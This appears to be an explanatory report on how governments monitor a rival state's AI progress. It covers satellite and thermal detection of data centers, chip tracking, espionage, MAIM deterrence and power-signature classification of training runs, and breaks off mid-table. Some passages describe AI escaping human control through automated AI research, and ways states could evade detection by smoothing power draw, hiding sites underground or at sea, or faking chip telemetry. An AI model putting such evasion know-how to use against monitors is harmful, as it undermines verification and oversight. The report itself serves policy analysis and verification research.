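# Detecting a Rival State's AI Progress: Satellites, Chip Tracking, Espionage and Warning Time

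## What an observer is trying to see

A government monitoring a rival state's AI progress wants to know how capable the rival's AI systems are, how quickly they are improving, and whether anyone there is running a project that could threaten it. Most of the methods are old intelligence techniques: satellites, intercepted messages, recruited agents, and reading what the other side publishes. AI is a newer target, and it is harder to monitor because private companies build most frontier AI (the most capable systems at a given time) and use much the same buildings and chips to run an ordinary chatbot as they would to train a system that a foreign defense ministry fears.

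An intelligence chief has to tell a head of government whether a rival is building AI that threatens the country, and whether the intelligence service would know in time to act. The job is hard because it depends on warning time, the interval between recognizing a dangerous project and that project reaching the feared capability.

The Trump administration's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) recommended that agencies "prioritize, collect, and distribute intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects" with national security implications. It gave the task jointly to the intelligence agencies, the Department of Energy, the White House and the government's AI testing center. By September 2026, such spying had become the subject of a diplomatic dispute. Xinhua's *China slams U.S. espionage against Chinese enterprises* (2026) reported that CIA deputy director Michael Ellis had called Chinese firms in AI,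 semiconductors and biotechnology legitimate targets for espionage, and that China's commerce ministry had demanded that the spying stop. CNA's *China slams 'bandit' CIA after economic espionage remarks* (2026) was more cautious, saying only that Ellis had "implied" that US agencies were spying on Beijing. *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported former officials' testimony that US agencies had not kept pace with China's own efforts to steal technology.

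A dangerous AI project is one that could give one state AI strong enough to overturn the balance of power, or that could escape human control. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes both dangers and distinguishes two kinds of military advantage. The first leaves nuclear deterrence intact, such as a cyberweapon that could wreck a country's infrastructure without warning. The second is a "strategic monopoly", in which AI might locate a rival's missile submarines and mobile launchers and so remove its ability to retaliate. Hendrycks and his co-authors worry most about losing control when AI systems take over AI research. In their example, an AI that matches a world-class researcher works at 100 times human pace and runs as 10,000 copies. Even if the overall speedup were only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year.

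The intelligence chief fears a capability, which a camera cannot photograph, so the observer collects indicators. An indicator is an observable sign that is more likely to appear if a dangerous project exists than if it does not, such as a very large order of chips or a group of well-known scientists who stop publishing.

### Compute, algorithms and data

AI progress depends mainly on compute, algorithms and data. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train, test and run AI systems. Algorithms are the design of the model and the procedure for training it. Data is the material the model learns from, such as text, computer code, images and worked solutions to problems. These inputs partly substitute for one another. For example, better algorithms raise algorithmic efficiency, which is how much capability a given amount of compute yields. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI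 Research* (Scher, 2026) argues that if governments restrict only compute, progress will continue through algorithms and data. Similarly, even a perfect count of a rival's chips would not reveal its progress in the other two.

An AI model is a very large set of numbers called weights, and training is the process that sets them. The weights start out close to random. The developer's software feeds the model data, measures the error in its output, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce that error, repeating this for weeks or months. Training a frontier model occupies many thousands of advanced chips working together. When the finished model is run, which is called inference, the weights stay fixed and the chips use them to answer a question or carry out a task. A single answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute that training took, but serving millions of people, or running thousands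 of AI researchers of the kind Hendrycks and colleagues imagine, can also fill a data center.

A model's weights are a file, and anyone who copies it has the model without needing the chips, staff or months that went into making it. A state that steals weights can therefore gain a capability while leaving almost none of the traces an analyst would expect to see beforehand.

Data centers hold chips of many makes and generations, so an observer needs a common unit to count compute. The usual one is the H100-equivalent (H100e), the computing power of one H100, a data-center chip from the American company Nvidia. If a Chinese chip has half the computing power of an H100, 20,000 of them count as 10,000 H100e. The unit is rough because it leaves out memory and how fast chips pass data to one another, so two sites with the same total may differ greatly in how well they can train a large model.

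### How a project leaves traces

Intelligence services sort their work by the source of the information. Imagery comes from satellites and aircraft, signals intelligence from intercepted communications or access to computer networks, and human intelligence from recruited agents, defectors and whistleblowers. Open-source intelligence comes from public material such as papers, permits, job notices and commercial satellite pictures. Scher adds financial intelligence, which could reveal chip rentals or a burst of hiring. In arms control, "national technical means" refers to the satellites, sensors and interception systems that a state operates without the other side's help.

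An AI project passes through roughly six stages, and different collectors have the best view of each.

| Stage | Typical traces | Who is best placed to collect them |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining chips | Orders, payments, customs records, resale through middlemen, rental contracts | Financial, signals and human intelligence; open sources |
| Building and powering a site | Cleared land, cooling equipment, substations, permits, construction contracts | Imagery; open sources |
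| Research experiments | Code, internal messages, hiring, scientists who fall silent | Human and signals intelligence; open sources |
| Large training run | Sustained power use and heat, network traffic, staff who know the schedule | Imagery and other sensors; signals and human intelligence |
| Internal use | Busy chips with no matching product, faster research, staff talk | Human and signals intelligence |
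| Release | The model itself, its price, technical reports | Open sources; direct testing |

An AI project's traces are largest near the beginning, during construction and the delivery of freight, and do not grow steadily as the danger grows. Scher points out that chips and data centers are the only inputs to AI with a notable physical footprint, and that AI research needs relatively few chips, so Scher judges this research harder to detect than the secret weapons programs of the past. Some experiments need only a handful of chips, which no known method would reliably find, so part of the progress in software is nearly invisible from outside.

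An observer has two advantages during the research stage. First, ideas that do well in small experiments often fail in large ones, so a team that wants to advance the frontier must eventually test at scale, and larger tests are easier to notice. Second, Scher estimates that the researchers who matter to frontier AI number in the thousands or tens of thousands, few enough for a large intelligence service to track. As AI systems take over more of the research, the service will learn less from tracking these people.

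A training run ties up so much equipment for so long that it is a bottleneck for the developer and a chance for observers to detect the project. Observers can see less after the run ends, when the developer can use the new model for its own research, or give it to its government, for months before any outsider has access. If the feared project involves AI improving AI, these months may be the most dangerous, and only an insider or someone who has broken into the network would see much. Foreign analysts get a great deal of evidence at once when the model is released, but only after this period has passed.

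Real projects don't always go through the stages in the table one at a time. A company trains one model while it builds the site for the next, and some owners can skip stages by renting chips abroad or taking over a data center built for another purpose. Covert projects, whose owners hide their existence, size or purpose, are the hardest to detect. Purpose is probably the easiest to hide, because the project can run in a large commercial data center, which needs no disguise.

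### Deterrence, espionage and verification

Hendrycks and colleagues propose a theory of deterrence that depends on a state's ability to see all this. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state that makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI can expect rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds, which is supposed to deter it from trying. The sabotage could start with hackers quietly degrading a training run, escalate to open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, and end with strikes on data centers. Rivals need espionage first to learn which project to hit, where it is and how far along it is. The threat must also be credible in advance, and a government that believes its project is hidden has little reason to fear an attack. Barnett and Scher (2025) argue in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that such a standoff is stable only while states have good visibility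 into each other's projects. They think visibility is probably high as long as frontier training takes many thousands of chips, but they warn that this could change. Analysts dispute whether MAIM could survive with poorer visibility.

Espionage is unilateral monitoring, in which one state watches another without its consent. In verification, both sides have accepted rules and each checks whether the other is keeping them. The rival declares its sites, lets inspectors in and answers questions, and the analyst can compare the evidence with a rule. Without an agreement, a giant data center breaks no rule, so the analyst has to judge what it is for from whatever the intelligence service managed to collect, some of which the rival may have planted.

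The same satellite can serve both purposes. Nuclear treaties from SALT I in 1972 to New START in 2010 allowed each party to monitor the other with its own "national technical means", such as satellites, and forbade interference with them, so an agreement can make a rival easier to observe even before any inspections. On paper, inspection rights can go much further. Scher cites the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which a member state can demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, with no right of refusal, though no state has ever done so. Hendrycks and colleagues hope the threat of sabotage would push governments toward mutual inspection, since a state that opens its data centers gives rivals less reason to attack them.

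Little of this exists for AI. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) recounts that on November 20, 2026, the day after meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, President Trump said the two had agreed to "some joint guardrails" for AI. China's own record of the meeting is short and adds little. This falls far short of allowing inspectors into data centers, so for now a government that wants to know about a rival's AI has to find out for itself.

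### Misses and false alarms

An observer can miss a dangerous project or raise a false alarm about a harmless one. Under MAIM, a state that misses a project may discover that its rival already has the decisive advantage. A false alarm may lead it to sabotage a data center that only runs consumer services, an example from Hendrycks and colleagues, and the owner will want to retaliate.

Reducing missed threats usually increases false alarms, and vice versa. An intelligence service that reports every large data center as suspect will seldom miss a dangerous one, but its government will soon stop listening to its warnings. The problem grows with the number of targets. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American companies with a changing group of dozens in China. If analysts in Washington wrongly flag one harmless laboratory in twenty,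 they can expect two false alarms from forty harmless laboratories.

Policymakers can miss a rival's progress even when the evidence is public. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek astonished Washington with a model close to the American frontier, and the news wiped about $1 trillion off US technology stocks. Many policymakers had no warning, although a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) noted that July that some open sources had been commenting on the company's significance for months before the surprise. Because DeepSeek was not hiding, the episode is better evidence about attention to public sources than about how well an intelligence service would detect a covert project.

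### The United States and China in late 2026

The most important rivalry here is between the United States and China, and the United States is ahead. Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts the American lead at six to nine months in November 2026. He says the United States has roughly seven times China's compute and that this gap is still widening. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also gives nine months as the upper figure. China is short of chips. It has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, against about 200 in the United States, so a shipment of advanced chips is probably a better sign of its AI progress than a new power line. Wang adds that Chinese laboratories rent or smuggle some of their chips, which makes the shipments harder to count.

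Even the gap between models on public sale is hard to measure. On October 9, 2026, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 percent, the smallest on record. Two months later, 祁 (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American large models ahead again?"), described a ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis in which the best American model scored 65 and the best Chinese one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 and came twelfth. The firm had revised its tests in late October, adding harder engineering and research tasks and more questions that developers could not see in advance. The same Kimi model had ranked fourth in the world under the earlier version. 祁 thinks the new tests revealed a weakness that the old ones had missed. That is plausible, but an analyst relying on a single version would have briefed a minister very differently depending on which one they used.

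A rival's intentions are partly public. Chinese laboratory heads talk freely about AI that improves itself, and jacquesthibs reports that the company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Current capabilities are harder to see, because the leading laboratories hold stronger models than they release. Researchers at IAPS asked in 2025 for more openness about American companies' internal models for this reason. Any ranking of released models therefore gives a foreign intelligence service only a lower bound on what its rival can do.

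## Finding the data centers

Large data centers are the easiest part of an AI project for outsiders to see, and commercial satellite images are now good enough for private researchers to find and measure many of them. The fullest public account of how to do this is *Methodology*, in which the nonprofit research group Epoch AI explains its database of large AI data centers. An intelligence service presumably has sharper cameras and can add secret sources, but it has to look for the same physical signs.

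### From a rumor to an address

Epoch AI usually starts by collecting leads from company announcements, news reports, social media and commercial databases, then searches satellite images once it knows roughly where to look. In one case, its researchers had read only that Amazon had data centers somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi. They scanned images of the county for freshly cleared land, zoomed in on the buildings there, and recognized them because they matched an Amazon site already identified in Indiana. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in an Ohio business park, the researchers also found Amazon and Microsoft sites.

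The main hall of a data center is a very large building with a flat, often pale roof. It looks much like a warehouse from above, so analysts check what surrounds it. A building with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse. A data center needs cooling equipment, backup generators and an electrical substation, and Epoch AI looks for all three together.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* (2026) describes what each feature looks like and how sharp an image must be to show it. Resolution is the width of ground that one pixel covers, so a smaller number means a sharper image.

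| Feature | Appearance from above | Resolution needed |
|---|---|---|
| Land clearing and new buildings | Changes between one image and the next | About 10 m, which Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free |
| Main hall | Largest building on the site, flat and often pale | 50 cm |
| Substation | Gray lot with transformers and thin steel frames | 50 cm |
| Backup generators | Rows of narrow boxes beside the hall, without fans | 50 cm |
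| Gas turbines for on-site power | Larger units with round exhaust stacks | 50 cm |
| Cooling towers | Blocks with a few very large round fans | 50 cm |
| Air-cooled chillers | Long boxes, each with many small fans | 30 cm or finer to count the fans |

The Federation drew most of these patterns from American sites, and some don't hold in other countries. Substations in China and the United Arab Emirates, for example, are often inside buildings. Paperwork varies even more. In the United States, a company usually needs an air-quality permit for its diesel generators, and the application may give their number and capacity, the site's address and even blueprints. Epoch AI relies heavily on these documents, but an analyst studying a more secretive country may not have them.

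### From cooling fans to computing power

A camera cannot see chips through a roof, but almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, and the owner has to install enough cooling to remove it. Epoch AI therefore estimates electricity use from the cooling equipment, and the number of chips from the electricity use.

The analyst first identifies the type of cooling, then counts the units and measures or counts their fans. Using specifications for hundreds of cooling products, Epoch AI has worked out how these visible features relate to the amount of heat a unit can remove. The next step is a simple formula:

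IT power = (cooling capacity per unit × number of units) ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the power available to the computing equipment alone. An overhead factor corrects for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. To estimate the whole facility's power capacity, Epoch AI multiplies IT power by about 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and by 1.4 for everyone else.

A second formula gives the number of chips:

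Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server and network overhead)

Epoch AI's general figure for this second overhead, which covers the power used by processors, memory and network switches, is 1.74. At that rate, 100 MW of IT power would support about 82,000 chips that draw 700 watts each, as an H100 does. The last step converts the chips to H100e by comparing their peak speed with an H100's.

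The weak point is that images can't show which type of chip a data center holds. Epoch AI infers the type from the site's owner and opening date, using separate estimates of which companies bought which chips. For example, it assumes that a Google data center opening in early 2026 holds the two types of Google chip then arriving at the company's sites. Such inferences are reasonable for a company that buys chips openly, but much less so for a state that hides its purchases.

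Manufacturers' specifications imply that the estimate of cooling capacity could also be off by a factor of two in either direction, depending on how the owner runs the equipment. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice. Where it had another figure for comparison, the model's estimates were between 77 and 118 percent of that figure, and the group expects 80 percent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. These results probably overstate the model's accuracy a little, since the researchers used the same comparison cases to tune it.

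One of its best results comes from a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska. The analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and the model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit listed the towers' water flow, which converts to about 212 MW. Yet Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* entry lists each building there at only 79 MW of IT power, so cooling capacity is better treated as an upper limit on the chips' power draw than as an estimate of it. Epoch AI also estimates that average consumption is only 60 to 80 percent of IT capacity.

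Larger mistakes come from misidentifying the equipment. Epoch AI at first mistook air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW for a single building, which was implausible for its size. Amazon's standard building has no obvious fans outside, although it can hold tens of thousands of chips. Analysts can correct such mistakes by comparing several kinds of evidence. Six estimates for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and the researchers settled on 147 MW.

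### Comparing images with announcements

The Federation of American Scientists tested how far satellite images can correct companies' claims about their own sites. Its first case was a 100 MW AI data center in Ajman, United Arab Emirates. The developer, Khazna, announced on October 15, 2024 that it had broken ground. A free Sentinel-2 image from the day before supports this. Even at 10 meters per pixel, the outline of the site and a strip of disturbed earth are visible.

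Khazna's next claim was less accurate. On April 21, 2025, it reported that the "steel structures" were complete, but an image from April 3 shows unfinished foundations and a large area of bare ground. The metal framework was only nearing completion in late August. The Federation acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures." Khazna had also first promised a working site by the third quarter of 2025, but by April it had moved the date to December 2026 for the first phase alone. A foreign analyst who trusted the original announcement would have expected the site more than a year too early.

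xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at Colossus, its data center in Memphis, Tennessee, but aerial photographs in spring 2025 showed 35. The company began removing the extra turbines after public complaints, and a satellite image from October showed 12. The spring photographs were taken from an aircraft hired for the purpose. A rival state would not let such an aircraft into its airspace, but the Federation thinks satellite images could have been used instead.

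Colossus also shows roughly how precise such estimates are. The local utility had said one new substation would supply 150 MW. The analyst saw a third substation of about the same size and inferred another 150 MW, which the utility's later statements broadly confirmed. Estimates based on the cooling equipment ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, while the published figure was 300 MW. That range is too wide to give an exact chip count, but it easily distinguishes Colossus from an ordinary corporate data center.

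In both cases the analyst already knew where to look. The Federation considers satellite images poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch, because even very large ones may look too generic. According to the Federation, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the computing power behind AI, went further in late 2024, arguing that images are of limited use for tracking the spread of compute because the number of chips, their type and their power use are hard to determine from them.

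I think later work has partly answered earlier doubts about estimating a data center's power, at least for large sites with visible cooling. The doubts about estimating its chips still hold. Epoch AI's chip figures depend on sales and ownership data, and without those data an analyst's estimate could be several times too high or too low. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) also recommends that governments track chips rather than rely on detecting rogue data centers.

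### What the 15 percent figure measures

Writers often cite 15 percent as the share of the world's compute that this method has found, but they describe the figure in different ways. It comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), which covered 13 large data centers in the United States. Together they held about 2.5 million H100e, out of roughly 15 million that chipmakers had delivered worldwide by late 2025, so the figure is a share of computing power. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI describing it the same way.

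*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) instead applies the 15 percent to the number of chips, reporting that Epoch AI had located the facilities housing that share of 20.2 million chips. One new chip can equal several H100s, so the share of chips may differ from the share of computing power.

Epoch AI's initial coverage was 15 percent because it chose to begin with a few very large American sites, so that figure is not a detection rate from a worldwide search. By December 3, 2026, it had expanded to 96 sites and estimated that they held 46 percent of deployed AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. Most of the database is still American, so this estimate is weak evidence of how much the same researchers would find in a country that restricts access to permits and local reporting.

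### Heat, electricity and underground sites

Ordinary satellite images are most useful for following construction. Once a site is complete, the outside changes little, and the analyst needs other evidence that the equipment is running. A sharp image can sometimes provide it. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* entry, which covers a Meta data center in Utah, treats colored streaks on the cooling fans, along with cars parked at the entrances, as strong evidence of operation. The streaks appear because many satellite cameras record each color at a slightly different moment, and the spinning blades move in between.

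*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) considers thermal cameras especially promising for finding concealed data centers, because the heat from so many chips is hard to mask. Scher and Thiergart suggest looking for buildings that stay within a narrow temperature range all day, since a data center's chips and cooling run constantly.

The images have become much sharper since then. The older Landsat-8 satellite has a thermal resolution of 100 meters, too coarse to separate the parts of a site. In December 2025, the British thermal-imaging company SatVu released an image with 3.5-meter resolution that shows the cooling systems and substations of a data center in Rockdale, Texas (SatVu 2025). The company's first satellite took the image before its camera failed, according to Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2*.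 SatVu launched the replacement in March 2026.

Thermal imaging can show that a data center isn't running even when its reported opening date has passed. In March 2026 the monitoring company SynMax used a drone to check a 50 MW unit at the Vineland data center, as described in *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures*. The unit had reportedly started up in October 2025 and its rooftop cooling was fully installed, but the thermal survey indicated that it was not operating. SynMax, which sells such surveys, could fly close to the building, so its result doesn't show how well a satellite would do over a rival's territory. Heat also doesn't reveal whether the chips are used for AI, since a site may be doing other computing, such as the bitcoin mining at Rockdale.

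Electricity records can also help find data centers. Demand from most commercial buildings rises and falls over the day, while a data center's stays high and nearly flat. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s need about 130 MW, far too much for a grid operator to overlook. Economists have similarly checked China's official growth figures against its energy consumption and suspected that the figures were too high.

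An observer first has to get electricity records, either from a cooperative utility or by stealing them. Then it has to rule out other facilities that draw power at a steady rate, such as smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines. US officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency sites in the United States, some using as much as 500 MW. A state can also power a data center without the grid. Scher and Thiergart point out that reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, enough for a cluster of 100,000 H100s. Electricity data is therefore most useful alongside images, because a building that looks ordinary but draws 10 MW around the clock is worth investigating.

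Underground data centers are even harder to find. Satellites may detect the digging. Wasil and colleagues cite a nongovernmental group that used commercial images to spot new tunneling at Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site. Intelligence agencies also have geophysical methods for detecting underground construction, but Scher and Thiergart caution that these may not distinguish a data center from any other tunnel or bunker.

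Once a data center is built, its compressors and fans vibrate and make noise, and its computers emit electromagnetic signals. Someone has to place sensors near the site to detect these signals, so Koopmanschap and Barten describe the sensors as a tool for confirming a suspicion. The owner may also be able to damp the vibrations. An underground data center still has to get rid of its heat, but Wasil and colleagues warn that the owner could pump the heat into a large body of water.

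### Why small sites are hard to find

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect data centers above about 10 MW, which they equate with 10,000 H100e, as long as nobody is trying to hide them. They reason that a 10 MW data center will probably have cooling towers or a large water-cooled plant, although its computers need only about 2,000 square meters. A row of towers beside such a small building stands out because, in the United States, 3 percent of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones.

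A 1 MW data center can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A 100 kW data center fits entirely in a 12-meter container with ordinary air-conditioning equipment, and nothing on the outside shows what it is.

The number of places to check also grows. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an earlier estimate by Pilz and Heim of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. If analysts again wrongly flag one harmless site in twenty, they will have to investigate 17 to 66 false alarms above 10 MW, which a large intelligence service could manage, but 500 to 1,500 above 0.1 MW. These counts exclude ordinary buildings with similar power demand, of which the United States alone has millions.

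The evidence for the 10 MW limit is thin. It comes mainly from one image classifier, built by the researcher Joshua Clymer, which identified every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below. Those four had capacities from 0.5 to 3.2 MW, so the test provides almost no evidence about sites between 3.2 and 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they relied on a single study and that intelligence agencies may do better. But they also think a state that actively conceals its work might hide a site of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100e, though hiding the larger one would be difficult.

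The limit in megawatts also corresponds to more computing power over time, because newer chips do more work with the same electricity. Google's Omaha site now has an estimated 199,000 H100e on 237 MW of IT power, and Epoch AI projects 904,000 H100e on 395 MW for the third quarter of 2028. At those ratios, a 10 MW site would go from about 8,400 H100e to about 23,000 without needing more cooling.

Those are averages across old and new buildings. The figures for each building show that a site filled only with new chips would hold much more. Epoch AI assigns every building the same 79 MW.

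| Omaha building | Start of operation | H100e added | 10 MW site with the same mix of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 40,000 | About 5,100 H100e |
| 2 | November 2024 | 48,000 | About 6,100 H100e |
| 3 | June 2026 | 111,000 | About 14,000 H100e |
| 4 | January 2028 (projected) | 304,000 | About 38,000 H100e |
| 5 | July 2028 (projected) | 401,000 | About 51,000 H100e |

The last two rows are uncertain. In May 2026 Google had cleared the land but had not started either building, and Epoch AI had to guess which chips they would use. A state without access to the best chips would also fit less computing power into 10 MW than Google can. Still, if analysts find sites by their visible cooling, the detection limit will stay near 10 MW while the compute that fits under it increases. By 2028, a limit of 10,000 H100e could be too low by a factor of five.

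### Under water or in disguise

A state could also try to hide a large data center on the seabed. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (September 2026), Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser asked whether observers could find an underwater cluster equivalent to 100,000 H100 chips. It would need 150 to 200 MW, and they picture it as 75 to 100 sealed pods spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares. Nothing close to this size exists underwater. The full-size capsule that Microsoft tested off Scotland from 2018 to 2020 drew 240 kW.

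Teague and colleagues doubt that thermal satellites would find underwater data center pods while they were running. Commercial pods now sit about 35 meters deep, where currents would usually spread the heat until the surface change was smaller than the natural variation of 0.3 to 0.5 °C. Satellites have tracked warm water from a South Korean nuclear plant for 100 kilometers, but that plant is around 30 times as powerful and releases its heat at the surface. Detection is more plausible in shallow, calm water. They roughly estimate that the surface of a sheltered bay or lake could warm by 0.7 to 2.4 °C.

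Listening is slightly more promising. The pods' transformers would hum at 100 or 120 Hz, depending on the local electricity supply, and a floating sensor might pick this up from 5 to 20 kilometers away. A foreign navy might have to place the sensor inside the state's territorial sea, which extends about 22 kilometers from the coast. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same frequencies, so the observer would probably still need a sonar survey of the seabed to be sure the sound came from pods. An alert host could detect the survey vehicle.

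The best time to detect an underwater data center is during construction. Only about 60 ships lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the heavy power cables such a cluster needs. These ships normally broadcast their positions, and radar satellites can spot one that has switched off its transponder, even at night or through cloud. Analysts can also watch the limited number of shipyards that can build large pressure vessels. Teague and colleagues expect repairs on a large underwater cluster to bring ships back repeatedly, which would give analysts more chances to detect it. When Meta trained one of its Llama 3 models on 16,384 chips, the run was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days.

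Teague and colleagues consider the seabed a less likely hiding place than a mine, an excavated cavern or an ordinary industrial building. Workers can easily reach the equipment in all of these, and digging can pass for mining or civil engineering. The industrial building is probably the hardest to notice during construction, since deliveries and staff attract no attention. Teague and colleagues think land sites may be easier to detect than underwater ones once they are finished. I agree, since a disguised building must keep drawing power and shedding heat for as long as it operates. But a real factory does both too, so an observer may need a delivery record or an insider's account to tell them apart.

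## Telling what a known data center is doing

A data center full of AI chips may be training a frontier model, running a laboratory's research or answering customers' questions, and its cooling equipment and substation look the same in each case. However, the site's second-to-second changes in power draw and the way data moves between its chips depend on the work. An observer who can measure these has a fair chance of recognizing a large training run, but will find it much harder to tell whether the chips are doing research or answering customers.

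### The rhythm of a training run

The chips in a large training run work in synchronized rounds. Each chip processes its share of the data, then all of them exchange results and update the weights before any can start the next round. Using production data, Choukse, Warrier and colleagues showed in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (2025) that a chip draws close to its maximum power while it calculates and can fall close to idle during the exchange. Most of the variation they measured repeated between 0.2 and 3 times a second. In the largest jobs, the swings can reach tens or hundreds of megawatts.

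According to *EasyRider* (2026), a cloud data center runs millions of small jobs and its total power draw changes over minutes or hours, while a large training cluster may shed 80 to 95 percent of its load in a fraction of a second. This is partly because the ups and downs of unrelated jobs mostly cancel. If 100 jobs each vary by 1 MW, the total typically varies by about 10 MW (1 MW times the square root of 100) when they are unrelated, but by 100 MW when they move in step. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) points out that serving AI models to customers may use smaller synchronized groups of servers, so its power draw is closer to the unrelated case. A laboratory running many separate experiments would probably look similar.

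The best public measurement comes from Dominion Energy, a utility in Virginia. In July 2025, the power on one of its lines began swinging by 10 to 15 MW after a nearby line went out of service, and the grid seemed to be growing unstable. *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior* (Mishra, Pudasaini et al., 2026) traced the swings to a 100 MW data center whose load was cycling at 0.4 Hz, or once every 2.5 seconds. The cycling had started before the outage, which only pushed more of the site's power through that line.

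Over about a year of recordings, the rhythm changed from 0.7 Hz in the summer of 2024 to most often 0.2 Hz afterward, and each pattern lasted at least several days. In *When AI Data Center Dynamics Shift*, Mishra, Delaree and colleagues (2026) identify the site as an AI training load and attribute such changes to operators altering their schedules and training methods. A change in rhythm therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the site has started training a new model.

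The swings at Dominion's site were 10 to 15 percent of its rated power, far below the figure in *EasyRider*. Perhaps only part of the site was being used for training, or the owner was already smoothing the load.

Available measurements give little support to the idea that a data center serving chatbot users should show a daily load pattern because people use chatbots more when they are awake. Ghosh, Luthra and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Conforming Load Pattern Analysis*, grouped 46 Dominion transformers by their load on two summer days. The group they took to be large cloud data centers had a nearly flat load, with a daily range less than a fifth of the residential group's. Its load also closely followed the outdoor temperature, because cooling takes more power in hot weather, so an afternoon peak may reflect the weather more than customer use. These were general cloud sites, and a site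 that only serves a chatbot could have a stronger daily pattern.

### Smoothing, mixed work and reinforcement learning

An observer can't treat smoothing of a data center's power draw as a sign of concealment, because owners may flatten it to keep large regular swings from damaging generators. Cheerla and Yogarathnam (2026) report in *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* that the American utility Southern Company limits a site's swings to 10 MW at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 Hz.

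Choukse and colleagues tested several ways to smooth out the power use of AI training. Their software gives a chip filler calculations whenever its real work pauses, and slows the training by less than 5 percent. Newer Nvidia chips can instead hold their power above a set floor. In a simulation with the floor at 90 percent of the chip's rated power, this raised energy use by 10.5 percent. The chip's power can still vary over a range of at least 20 percent of its rated power, so a large job might remain detectable.

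Batteries or capacitors in the server racks can remove more of the rhythm in power use without wasting energy on filler work. They charge when the chips are waiting and discharge when the chips are busy. *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) reports building a unit that supplies up to 10 kW of buffered power and costs $3,500 in parts. If the cost grew in proportion, the parts for 100 MW of buffering would cost about $35 million, a small fraction of the price of the chips.

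Running several jobs at once also complicates the signal. In a three-hour recording from the Dominion site, Mishra and colleagues found what were probably two processes, one slow and steady and the other arriving in five bursts with frequencies up to 7 Hz. Their software marked the start and end of all five bursts, so simultaneous jobs can sometimes be distinguished, but it is harder to say how much of the site each one is using.

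Reinforcement learning may be a bigger problem for observers. The model produces many attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and the developer's software adjusts the weights to favor the better ones. Producing the attempts is inference, so a run could look for long periods as if the data center were serving customers, with short weight updates in between. The developer could also run inference and weight updates on separate chips. Public power measurements of large reinforcement learning runs appear to be lacking. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues more generally that training and inference may become too similar for monitors to distinguish reliably.

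### How well software can classify the work

Researchers have tested whether software can recognize AI training from physical measurements. Most assume an arms-control agreement that lets an inspector install instruments, and an owner who may try to cheat.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used readings that Nvidia chips report about themselves once a second, such as temperature, power and memory use. An owner could fake these readings, so *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) used a current probe clamped around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used a similar probe but trained the software only on the work the owner had declared, so that the software would flag anything else. *Detecting AI Training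 in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a power meter for an entire site.

| Study | Setting | Main result | Result against the hardest disguises | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine types of Nvidia chip | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% accuracy | Readings from inside the chips that the owner can't alter |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | One H200 | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detection, or at least 98% with an extra rule | Probe on the chip's power cables |
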